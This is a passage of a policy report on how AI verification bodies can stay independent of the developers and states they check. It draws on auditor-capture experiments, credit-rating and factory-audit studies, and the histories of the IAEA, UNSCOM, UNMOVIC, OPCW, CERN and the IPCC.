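Money alone does not explain the results either. An auditor who misreported had a 5% chance of losing 25 tokens, an expected loss of 1.25. When firms could choose their auditor, a good report improved the auditor's chance of a better client in the next round, which was worth about 12.5 tokens even in the second study. A purely selfish auditor in that position would therefore always have reported "good". Yet these auditors reported 58% of the apparently bad firms as bad in the second study, though they were more lenient in the first, when being chosen was worth twice as much. The leniency calculation in the theory of capture left out conscience, which seems to have influenced these auditors, but less when leniency paid better.

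If the finding about payment holds outside the laboratory, developers, who have the money, could keep paying for verification as long as somebody else chose the verifier. On this evidence, the bigger problem with Illinois' SB 315 is that it lets developers choose their auditors, not that it makes them pay.

### Bond ratings and the issuer-pays model

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Agencies once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the two largest American agencies switched to charging the issuer, the company that borrows the money. An advantage of this issuer-pays model is that everybody can see the ratings for free, whereas an agency funded by subscriptions has to keep its ratings from non-subscribers. An AI verifier would face the same choice, and it would be hard to defend a system in which only paying customers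 learned whether a model was dangerous.

An issuer that pays for its own rating wants a high one, because it can then borrow more cheaply, and it can take its business to another agency if it doesn't get one. Issuers can also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the one they like best. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make honest mistakes about a bond, some too harsh and some too generous, investors will see only the most generous rating. According to Duflo and colleagues, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that they would take payment upfront. An agency then earns something even if the issuer dislikes its opinion.

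*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) measures the effect of charging issuers by comparing Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

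The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P became more generous only where it had a reason to, with bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. In the journal version (2012), the second group is bonds of lower credit quality.

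Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or the bond market cannot easily explain the result. Something else could have changed inside S&P in 1974, but it would have had to affect mainly the bonds that earned S&P high fees. The comparison shows that who paid affected the rating, but it cannot show which rating was right. S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) comes closer to answering that, because it looks at which firms later defaulted. Firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but they did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.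 Long-term clients might still differ from other firms in ways the data did not capture, but if they were safer borrowers, they should have defaulted less often.

### The ratings before 2008

The conflict of interest caused most of its harm in the market for securities built from pools of mortgages and other debts. Many of these securities had high ratings before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Moody's employees testified to Congress that after the company went public, managers pushed them to focus on revenue and market share.

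Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help show where the problem arises. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, one of the most complex of these securities. The team that monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the team that issued them, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI verifier could apply this by keeping the staff who negotiate with a developer apart from the staff who sign the findings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies, and found a larger difference where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

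A client may be able to offer an auditor something more valuable than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. A rule about who pays for AI audits would leave this incentive in place unless it also covered the auditor's other work for the developer.

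The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model. It acknowledges the potential conflict of interest but concludes that the model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Its main evidence is that higher-rated securities defaulted less over ten years, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the crisis. This shows only that the agencies ranked the securities correctly, which they could have done while rating all of them too generously. The ranking may be enough for an investor comparing two bonds, but a safety verifier usually has to say whether a model meets a threshold, and a uniformly generous verifier will pass models that should fail.

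A better argument for issuer-pays is that other payers have interests too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some institutions must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an investor who wants a high return benefits when a risky bond gets a good grade. The agency may have been giving its customers what they wanted, as issuer-paid agencies did. Fazeli's paper is a draft about one agency, and Egan-Jones might have upgraded some of these bonds because it thought the market had underpriced them. But his explanation is plausible. If an international body's member states paid for AI verification, some might also prefer a generous grade, for instance because their own ministries and armies wanted to use the model.

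### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check pay, working hours and safety against a code of conduct. The audit is sometimes paid for by the supplier instead of the brand. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. According to their summary of the results, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did.

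Nobody assigned the payers at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may really have fewer violations, perhaps because they are better run or more eager to win new customers. The finding also seems to conflict with Pensamiento and Valdés, whose auditors did not become more lenient when the firm merely paid them. The most likely explanation is that a factory that pays for its audit often chooses the auditor as well. If so, the factory data would show the combined effect of paying and choosing, and the laboratory results would show which of the two matters. No one has yet confirmed this explanation in the field.

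Auditors in the same data also found fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. Familiarity could make auditors more forgiving, as Kwak would predict, but the factory might also have fixed the problems found on the first visit. Still, Mählmann's data on defaults show that at least some long relationships bring better grades without better performance. This is a reason to rotate the evaluators now embedded in AI companies, even when nobody doubts their honesty.

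### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation in 2026 has most of the features that accompanied lenient reports in these studies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. That is closer to Gujarat before the reform than to the bond market. Investors eventually learned which bonds had defaulted, which may be why S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category. Outsiders may never learn that a developer's claim about its internal models was false, just as nobody in Gujarat routinely checked the auditors' readings.

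The remedies are harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis. Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because the limit on particulates was a number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. Methods of evaluating AI are still maturing, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, and two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator whose pay depended on matching a second team would have a reason to guess that team's answer. Paying for accuracy is better suited to the factual parts of verification, such as which version of a model a company tested and on what date. A repeat check would also need a frozen copy of the model, because a developer can change a model much faster than a factory can rebuild a boiler.

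Another method does not need an agreed measure. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the inspector's employer secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. Somebody could test AI evaluators this way by planting a known flaw in a model or a false entry in a set of logs, but they would need the developer's cooperation and would have to be sure that the developer did not warn the evaluator.

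The small number of developers also makes evaluators more dependent on each one. Gujarat had several hundred plants and about forty audit firms, so an auditor who upset one client could find others. An AI evaluator might have only five possible clients. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessor organisations are small enough to become dependent on a single company's contracts. Even random assignment helps less in such a small field, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report will probably evaluate the same developer again within a year or two.

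Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors' assignments should last longer than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn, as it does in frontier AI. But Mählmann associated longer relationships with undeserved good grades, so a verifier would have to accept inspectors who either know less about the developer or are closer to it. Regular checks by a second team would make longer assignments less risky.

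All of these remedies depend on the inspected party being unable to refuse the inspector. In the laboratory, firms could not refuse an auditor. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could in principle lose its water and electricity, yet between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted none in a given year. The new rules did not noticeably change that share. For assigned evaluators to work in AI, a law or a contract would have to oblige developers to accept them.

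Only a state can pass such a law, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about capture by states. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate reports and helped to design the reform. The factory audits crossed borders, but they were private arrangements between brands and suppliers. None of these studies included an inspector whose findings could embarrass the government that paid her, or who inspected a national champion. Fazeli's investors are the nearest equivalent, since they paid for the judgement and stood to gain from it. An international AI body would, from the start, have funders with the same kind of stake in its findings.

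## Case histories of arms control inspectorates

Arms control offers the evidence about capture by states that the experiments lack, because its inspectors check governments that also fund them and sit on their boards. Four bodies have the longest records. The IAEA has checked nuclear material from its base in Vienna since around 1960. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it at the end of 1999. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the ban on those weapons since 1997. The five questions of independence have different answers for each:

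| | IAEA | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members' dues, plus voluntary gifts | Governments that lent staff and equipment, plus Iraqi money | A share of Iraq's oil sales | Members' dues; owners of chemical weapons also pay for checks on them |
| Who supplies staff | The agency, but a state can refuse an inspector | Mostly governments | The UN | The organisation, usually for seven years at most; a state can refuse an inspector in advance |
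| Who grants access | The inspected state, under its agreement | The Security Council, over Iraq's objections | The Security Council, over Iraq's objections | The inspected state, under the treaty |
| Who controls publication | The board; detailed reports are confidential | The chairman, reporting to the Council | The chairman, reporting to the Council | The organisation; inspection reports are confidential |
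| Who can end its work | A state that leaves the treaty or shuts its doors | The Security Council | The Security Council | A state that leaves the treaty; members can also dismiss the director-general |

### Money and staff at the IAEA

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), that budget covers inspections, but improvements in inspectors' capabilities depend increasingly on voluntary funding and in-kind contributions. The agency lists 17 improvements that most need outside support, including new laboratory instruments for environmental samples and better surveillance cameras. Donors can therefore influence which methods improve. This danger seems modest, since support programmes are run by the European Commission and 23 states, including the United States, Russia and China.

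The agency is also exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. Such a fund would be harder for an AI inspectorate to manage safely, because the obvious donors of computing power and engineers are the companies it would inspect.

Member states have also used their dues as a threat. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and the following year the IAEA's general conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegates walked out, and the United States withheld its dues for some months until it was assured that Israel remained a full member. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna now cites this episode, with declassified American documents, as proof that the United States used the budget to shield an ally. Iran has an interest in this interpretation, but the walkout and the withheld dues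 are not in dispute. The conflict was over Israel's membership, however, and no inspector had to change a finding.

Poorer members, by contrast, risk losing their vote, because any state that falls about two years behind on its dues loses it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one member of the 35-member board could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was behind on its dues.

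The IAEA hires its own inspectors, but the standard safeguards agreement lets a state object to any of them, before or after their appointment, and the agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board. In September 2023 Iran used its right to object and barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. The agency protested, but admitted that the agreement formally allowed it. A state can therefore remove the inspectors who know its facilities best, even though it cannot choose its inspectors. The power to remove them is part of what the Gujarat factories lost when researchers began to assign their auditors.

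### The programme that inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere in the country. The agency learnt the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors everywhere.

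The inspectors accurately accounted for the material Iraq had declared, at the places it had declared. Their job went no further, so nobody had to corrupt them. Governments had set those limits when they negotiated the standard agreement in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries, pressed hard for inspections that would not burden their companies or expose trade secrets. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that right to look for hidden activity.

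An AI verifier that tested only what a developer showed it could fail as the inspectors in Iraq did. The worrying influence in that case came decades earlier, when states with industries to protect wrote the inspectors' terms of reference.

The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including the manufacture of certain equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations to resolve questions, and can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of unreported uranium. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers and stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the deal.

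### Shut out of Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of that month for their safety, according to a November 2026 report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

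Inspectors then regained some access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, and by November the IAEA (2025) reported inspecting many of the facilities the attacks had not touched. On 20 November the board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. When a new war broke out in February 2026, the agency stopped all field work in the country. In June the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had just carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

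Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that, as of 19 November, Iran had still given them no access to the bombed sites. The inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

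The IAEA has lost access in Iran and admits it. In its November report, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It does not accuse Iran of doing so. A captured agency might have inspected Bushehr, where there was little to find, and reported that cooperation was going well.

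Governments have more control over what happens to such findings. The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but according to a statement published by the UK government (2026), the board deferred this in June 2025, to give Iran time to change course, and again that September. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it non-compliant. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The United States, which had bombed the sites, was one of the resolution's four sponsors. Iran's allies Russia and China opposed it, and both can veto any action by the Council.

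If an AI agency had a similar board, votes about American or Chinese developers would probably follow alliances too. The IAEA at least keeps the inspectors' findings separate from its members' votes. But the November report was confidential, and the public learnt of it through journalists who had seen a copy.

Iran disputes the IAEA's neutrality. It has called the agency's reporting "politically influenced", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Grossi has called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable", but Iran wants the agency to condemn these strikes in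 particular, and the country that carried out some of them is the agency's largest funder.

Iran also worries about where the inspectors' information will go. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep its work confidential. The argument is convenient for a government that has to account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but the fear is reasonable given what happened to the inspectors in Iraq.

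### UNSCOM and the spies

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had stronger rights than any inspectorate before it. Its teams could go anywhere in Iraq without warning, and Iraq had no say in who served on them.

UNSCOM had to start quickly and had no steady budget, so it borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying their salaries. Few people outside national weapons programmes and intelligence services knew how to find hidden weapons. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for UNSCOM, and several governments, including Israel's, gave it intelligence.

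This worked well as disarmament. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. It also exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, partly by tracing purchases of more growth medium (the nutrient in which bacteria multiply) than any hospital system needed. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological warfare agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted that it had filled weapons with them only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

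In 1996, UNSCOM began listening in on Iraqi radio communications to find out how officials were hiding weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had taken over much of this work and was using it to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's government. That March, *The Washington Post* reported a separate operation that UNSCOM's leaders apparently knew nothing about. American technicians had installed a radio relay for UNSCOM's remote cameras and hidden equipment in it that intercepted Iraqi military communications.

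The newspapers relied largely on unnamed officials, but named people with first-hand knowledge support their general account. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the inspections, described the eavesdropping in his book *Endgame* (1999). Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other Council members had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, such as tracking Saddam Hussein's movements. Ritter had fallen out with the US government, but Ekéus had no obvious grievance of that kind. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, denied that he had let any government use UNSCOM for spying.

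By then UNSCOM's inspections were over. Butler withdrew his inspectors in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began to bomb Iraq, and Iraq never let them back. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years and had accused the inspectors of spying long before anyone produced evidence, so the spying does not explain all of its behaviour. But the spying did make the accusation true, and it reduced support for UNSCOM on the Council.

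A state captured part of UNSCOM's equipment and staff without needing UNSCOM to falsify a finding, and UNSCOM's reports on Iraqi weapons may have remained quite accurate. For an AI inspectorate, the equivalent would be a seconded engineer who honestly checked a rival country's safety tests but also copied its training methods. Developers and their home states would have good reason to shut out any body that could not prevent this.

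### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council designed UNMOVIC with these problems in mind. Resolution 1284 made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The UN recruited them from as many countries as it could and paid them from a small share of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales. UNSCOM had received some of this money in its last years, but UNMOVIC could afford to do without free staff.

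Iraq was therefore paying for its own inspection, which resembled an issuer-pays arrangement except that Iraq could neither choose the inspectors nor withhold the money. The result fits Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory finding that the harm came from choosing the auditor rather than from paying. A levy on AI developers could work the same way if a government collected it and the developers had no say in how the verifier spent it.

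Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, took tips from national intelligence services but insisted on giving nothing in return. His inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. Blix later said that they had followed up intelligence tips at about three dozen sites, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any.

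The United States invaded anyway. Its own search teams then spent more than a year looking for stockpiles and found none, so UNMOVIC had been right despite enormous pressure from the most powerful member of the Security Council. I think this is the best evidence in arms control that staffing and funding rules can keep inspectors neutral. But it is a single case, much of the credit may belong to Blix personally, and Iraq let his inspectors in only because an army was gathering on its border.

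### How the chemical industry helped to design its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to much of the private chemical industry, because many ordinary chemical plants could make poison gas or its ingredients. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators through the 1980s, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. The industry wanted to distance itself from chemical weapons and to avoid tighter export controls. The American association later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

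In return, the industry got inspections it could accept. Chemicals are grouped by how dangerous they are, and the less dangerous groups get lighter inspections. A plant that makes the most common listed chemicals gets five days' notice of a visit, which lasts at most a day unless both sides agree to extend it. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year across these plants and the other ordinary chemical plants it declares, however many it has.

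The inspected parties helped to make the rules milder, which could be called capture by design. But the alternative may have been no inspectors at all, as later happened with biological weapons. Under Carpenter and Moss's distinction, this looks like weak capture at worst, because the public is better off with the OPCW than without it. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical agents its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

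### Managed access, step by step

The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, in which one member accuses another and inspectors go to the suspected site, declared or not. Governments feared that rivals would use it to spy on military bases and factories, so they negotiated detailed rules for managed access:

1. The accusing state names the site and its suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members. If most members are merely reluctant, the inspection goes ahead.
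2. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can propose a different boundary around the site, and while the two sides negotiate, inspectors watch the exits to see that nobody drives the evidence away.
3. Within 108 hours of the team's arrival, the state must give it access inside the boundary. The team then has up to 84 hours to look around.
4. Inside, the state can clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether particular banned or listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them, or, in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a room.
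5. If the state hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object has nothing to do with the accusation.
6. The inspectors report the facts they found and how much access and cooperation they received.

Limiting what a sample can reveal is the most useful idea here for AI. An inspector who needs to know only whether a model has a certain capability might not need to see its weights, and engineers are working on technical ways to make this possible. The inspection timetable would work badly for AI, because a developer could delete a model or rewrite its logs in minutes. A state has more than four days from the team's arrival before it must open the site, which is tolerable because nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove.

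No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The right to request one may have deterred some cheating, but because it has never been used, it is weak evidence that managed access works under hostile conditions. Members seem to have feared that they would look foolish if an inspection found no violation, and that the accused state might request an inspection of them in return. The United States also weakened challenge inspections through its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and keeps samples from leaving the country for analysis. The treaty contains no such exceptions, so this is a clear case of a home state limiting inspectors' access after agreeing to it.

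Routine inspections of private plants have used milder forms of managed access many times, with few serious complaints about lost trade secrets. In these inspections, inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration, and nobody has accused its owners of wrongdoing.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In 2000 its members unanimously reappointed him for a second term, due to run until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of financial mismanagement, bias and ill-considered initiatives, and suggested that it might stop paying its dues. When he refused to resign, it called a special session of the member states, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

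Bustani believed he was removed because of Iraq. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and might have weakened the case for war. American officials said the reason was his management. The organisation was short of money, but partly because members were late in paying their dues and their bills for weapons inspections. No public evidence settles the motive for his removal.

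Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him the rest of his salary and €50,000 in moral damages. The members had given only vague reasons for the dismissal, and the tribunal held that letting them dismiss a director-general at will would expose officials to political pressure.

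He won his case, but by then another director-general had been in office for a year. His successors knew that a large contributor had removed the head of the organisation and that the organisation itself had to pay the compensation. A court that can only award compensation afterwards does little to protect an inspectorate's independence. An AI agency would need a rule that kept its director in office until an independent panel had heard specific charges.

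### The inspectorate for biological weapons that never began

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added them. Under the chairman's final draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants, including vaccine factories. Small teams would have visited a random selection of these to encourage accurate declarations. They would also have investigated when one state accused another.

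The American drug companies' trade association, PhRMA, accepted investigations of specific accusations but opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secrets can include its microbe strains and the conditions in which it grows them, and an expert might learn a lot from a brief visit. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so a visit could also raise a damaging suspicion that the company could never fully disprove.

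In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft altogether. He argued that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching cheats, because they need little space or equipment and can clean up before a visit.

The protocol's defenders, who included Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's biodefence laboratory, had answers to most of these objections. The draft let the host decide how much visitors saw on a routine visit. Trial visits in several countries had protected companies' secrets, and drug factories were already open to government safety inspectors. The visits were meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to prove a country innocent.

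These were good answers to the industry, except that safety inspectors usually work for a government that the company trusts or at least cannot avoid, while the protocol would have sent in foreigners. The defenders had more trouble answering the charge that the visits would find nothing, because each concession that protected secrets also made the visits less thorough. For *House of Cards* (2001), the researcher Amy Smithson brought together American industry scientists, who thought that inspections could work but that those in the draft protocol were too weak.

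The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and copied a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. The protocol would have required declarations about biodefence work. It is hard to tell how much Washington was protecting its drug companies rather than itself, and resolving the companies' worries would not have removed the government's.

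Frontier developers resemble drug companies more than chemical plants, because so much of their value lies in information that an inspector could carry away. Their home governments also use their models for defence. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, which suggests that an industry and its home state can prevent one from being created when both object.

### How far the analogy reaches

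All these inspectors dealt with states, and the most successful of them counted things. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of the isotope, so the agency could say it was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. AI has no such unit, because the number of chips a developer has does not show what its models can do, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another.

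Krawec examined the IAEA's tools individually instead of asking whether AI needs a similar agency. She listed 24 that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and looked for an equivalent of each for model development and for computing hardware. She then assessed how technically difficult each would be, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would want to adopt it, and how soon it could start. These assessments are her own judgement, since nobody has yet tried most of the tools on AI.

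Krawec rates the IAEA's database of open-source information as highly feasible for AI. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. Researchers could build a similar public database about AI developers without anyone's permission. She gives a medium feasibility rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish more than the law requires, such as incident reports and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. She gives a low rating to a complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

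The most feasible of the three tools is also the most independent of developers, since nobody can withdraw access to public information. But it would reveal the least about models that a company uses only internally. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does when it compares a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and what others publish. To go undetected, a false declaration then has to match evidence that the state does not control. She also suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which offers members nuclear technology and training, as a model for rewarding compliance in AI.

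In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, is more hopeful about hardware. He argues that computing supply chains should be easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them. An agency could know where the largest data centres are, check that chips and model weights are not going missing, and audit the systems there against minimum standards of safety and security. Rivals would then know that everyone was meeting those standards, which would give them some breathing room.

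Brundage wrote the essay during the bombing of Iran, and it is mostly about what such an agency could not do. In his view, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but the crisis still happened because governments can agree on the facts and still not know what to do about a state that rejects the rules. Iran later attacked the IAEA's impartiality, which suggests that he somewhat overstated the agreement but strengthens his conclusion.

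He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An agency inspecting AI could probably track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest hundred. It might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing automated research.

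With AI, there may also be much less time to respond. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats could act on a warning. Brundage thinks a dangerous change to an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help human inspectors keep up. The most capable auditors would probably be built on models from the companies under inspection, so an agency would have to consider who supplies its software as well as its staff.

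## Case histories of scientific collaborations and regulators of global industries

Arms inspectors deal mainly with governments, but an AI body would also have to deal every day with companies and their scientists. Some civilian bodies have done that for decades. States share the cost of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies vehicle exhaust with money from vehicle makers. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica and the International Maritime Organization in London write rules for deep-sea mining and shipping, and critics accuse both of being too close to those industries.

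### CERN and joint ownership

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. CERN now has 25 members, which pay roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total, but like every other member it has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention rules out military work, requires the laboratory to publish its results and forbids staff to take instructions from governments.

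CERN's member states still decide who may take part. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the council let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, which ended the work of several hundred scientists from Russian institutes. The states made that decision for political reasons, and CERN's scientists had to accept it.

CERN has good ways of checking its own claims. Two separate teams built different detectors on its largest accelerator, and in July 2012 both announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. A second team also helped correct a mistake. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, timed neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away, and they seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The OPERA team published the result and asked other physicists to look for the error. It then found a badly connected cable, and another experiment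 in the same laboratory measured a normal speed.

The OPERA physicists wanted to know if they were wrong, but a company about to release a valuable model may not. CERN's members also own the accelerator jointly, so none needs another's permission to inspect it. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want a jointly owned laboratory to build advanced models. Its members could examine those models freely, but they would learn nothing about the ones private companies were building. The laboratory would also be a developer, with the usual incentives to believe its own models were safe, so somebody else would have to check it.

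### The IPCC's review and its rules on interests

Every few years, the IPCC has several hundred scientists review published research on climate change, but it does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate these scientists, and a group of scientists elected by the governments selects them. The scientists who write the reviews are unpaid, and the IPCC's small central budget comes from voluntary contributions by states.

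In 2007 the IPCC wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report rather than peer-reviewed research, and the IPCC's authors had not properly dealt with reviewers' doubts about it. When the mistake became a scandal in early 2010, newspapers were also questioning IPCC chairman Rajendra Pachauri's work for companies. An accounting firm found no evidence that he had profited personally.

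The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies of science, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessments successful overall but found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, authors or staff. It recommended such a policy, shorter terms for the chairman and stricter handling of sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

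The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 that requires authors and officials to declare their interests. A committee of the panel's own leaders and two lawyers from its parent agencies oversees the system. The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions, so a scientist with firm views about climate change may serve if she has nothing to gain from the conclusion. An AI body would need the same distinction, because most people who know enough to test frontier models already have views about how dangerous the models are.

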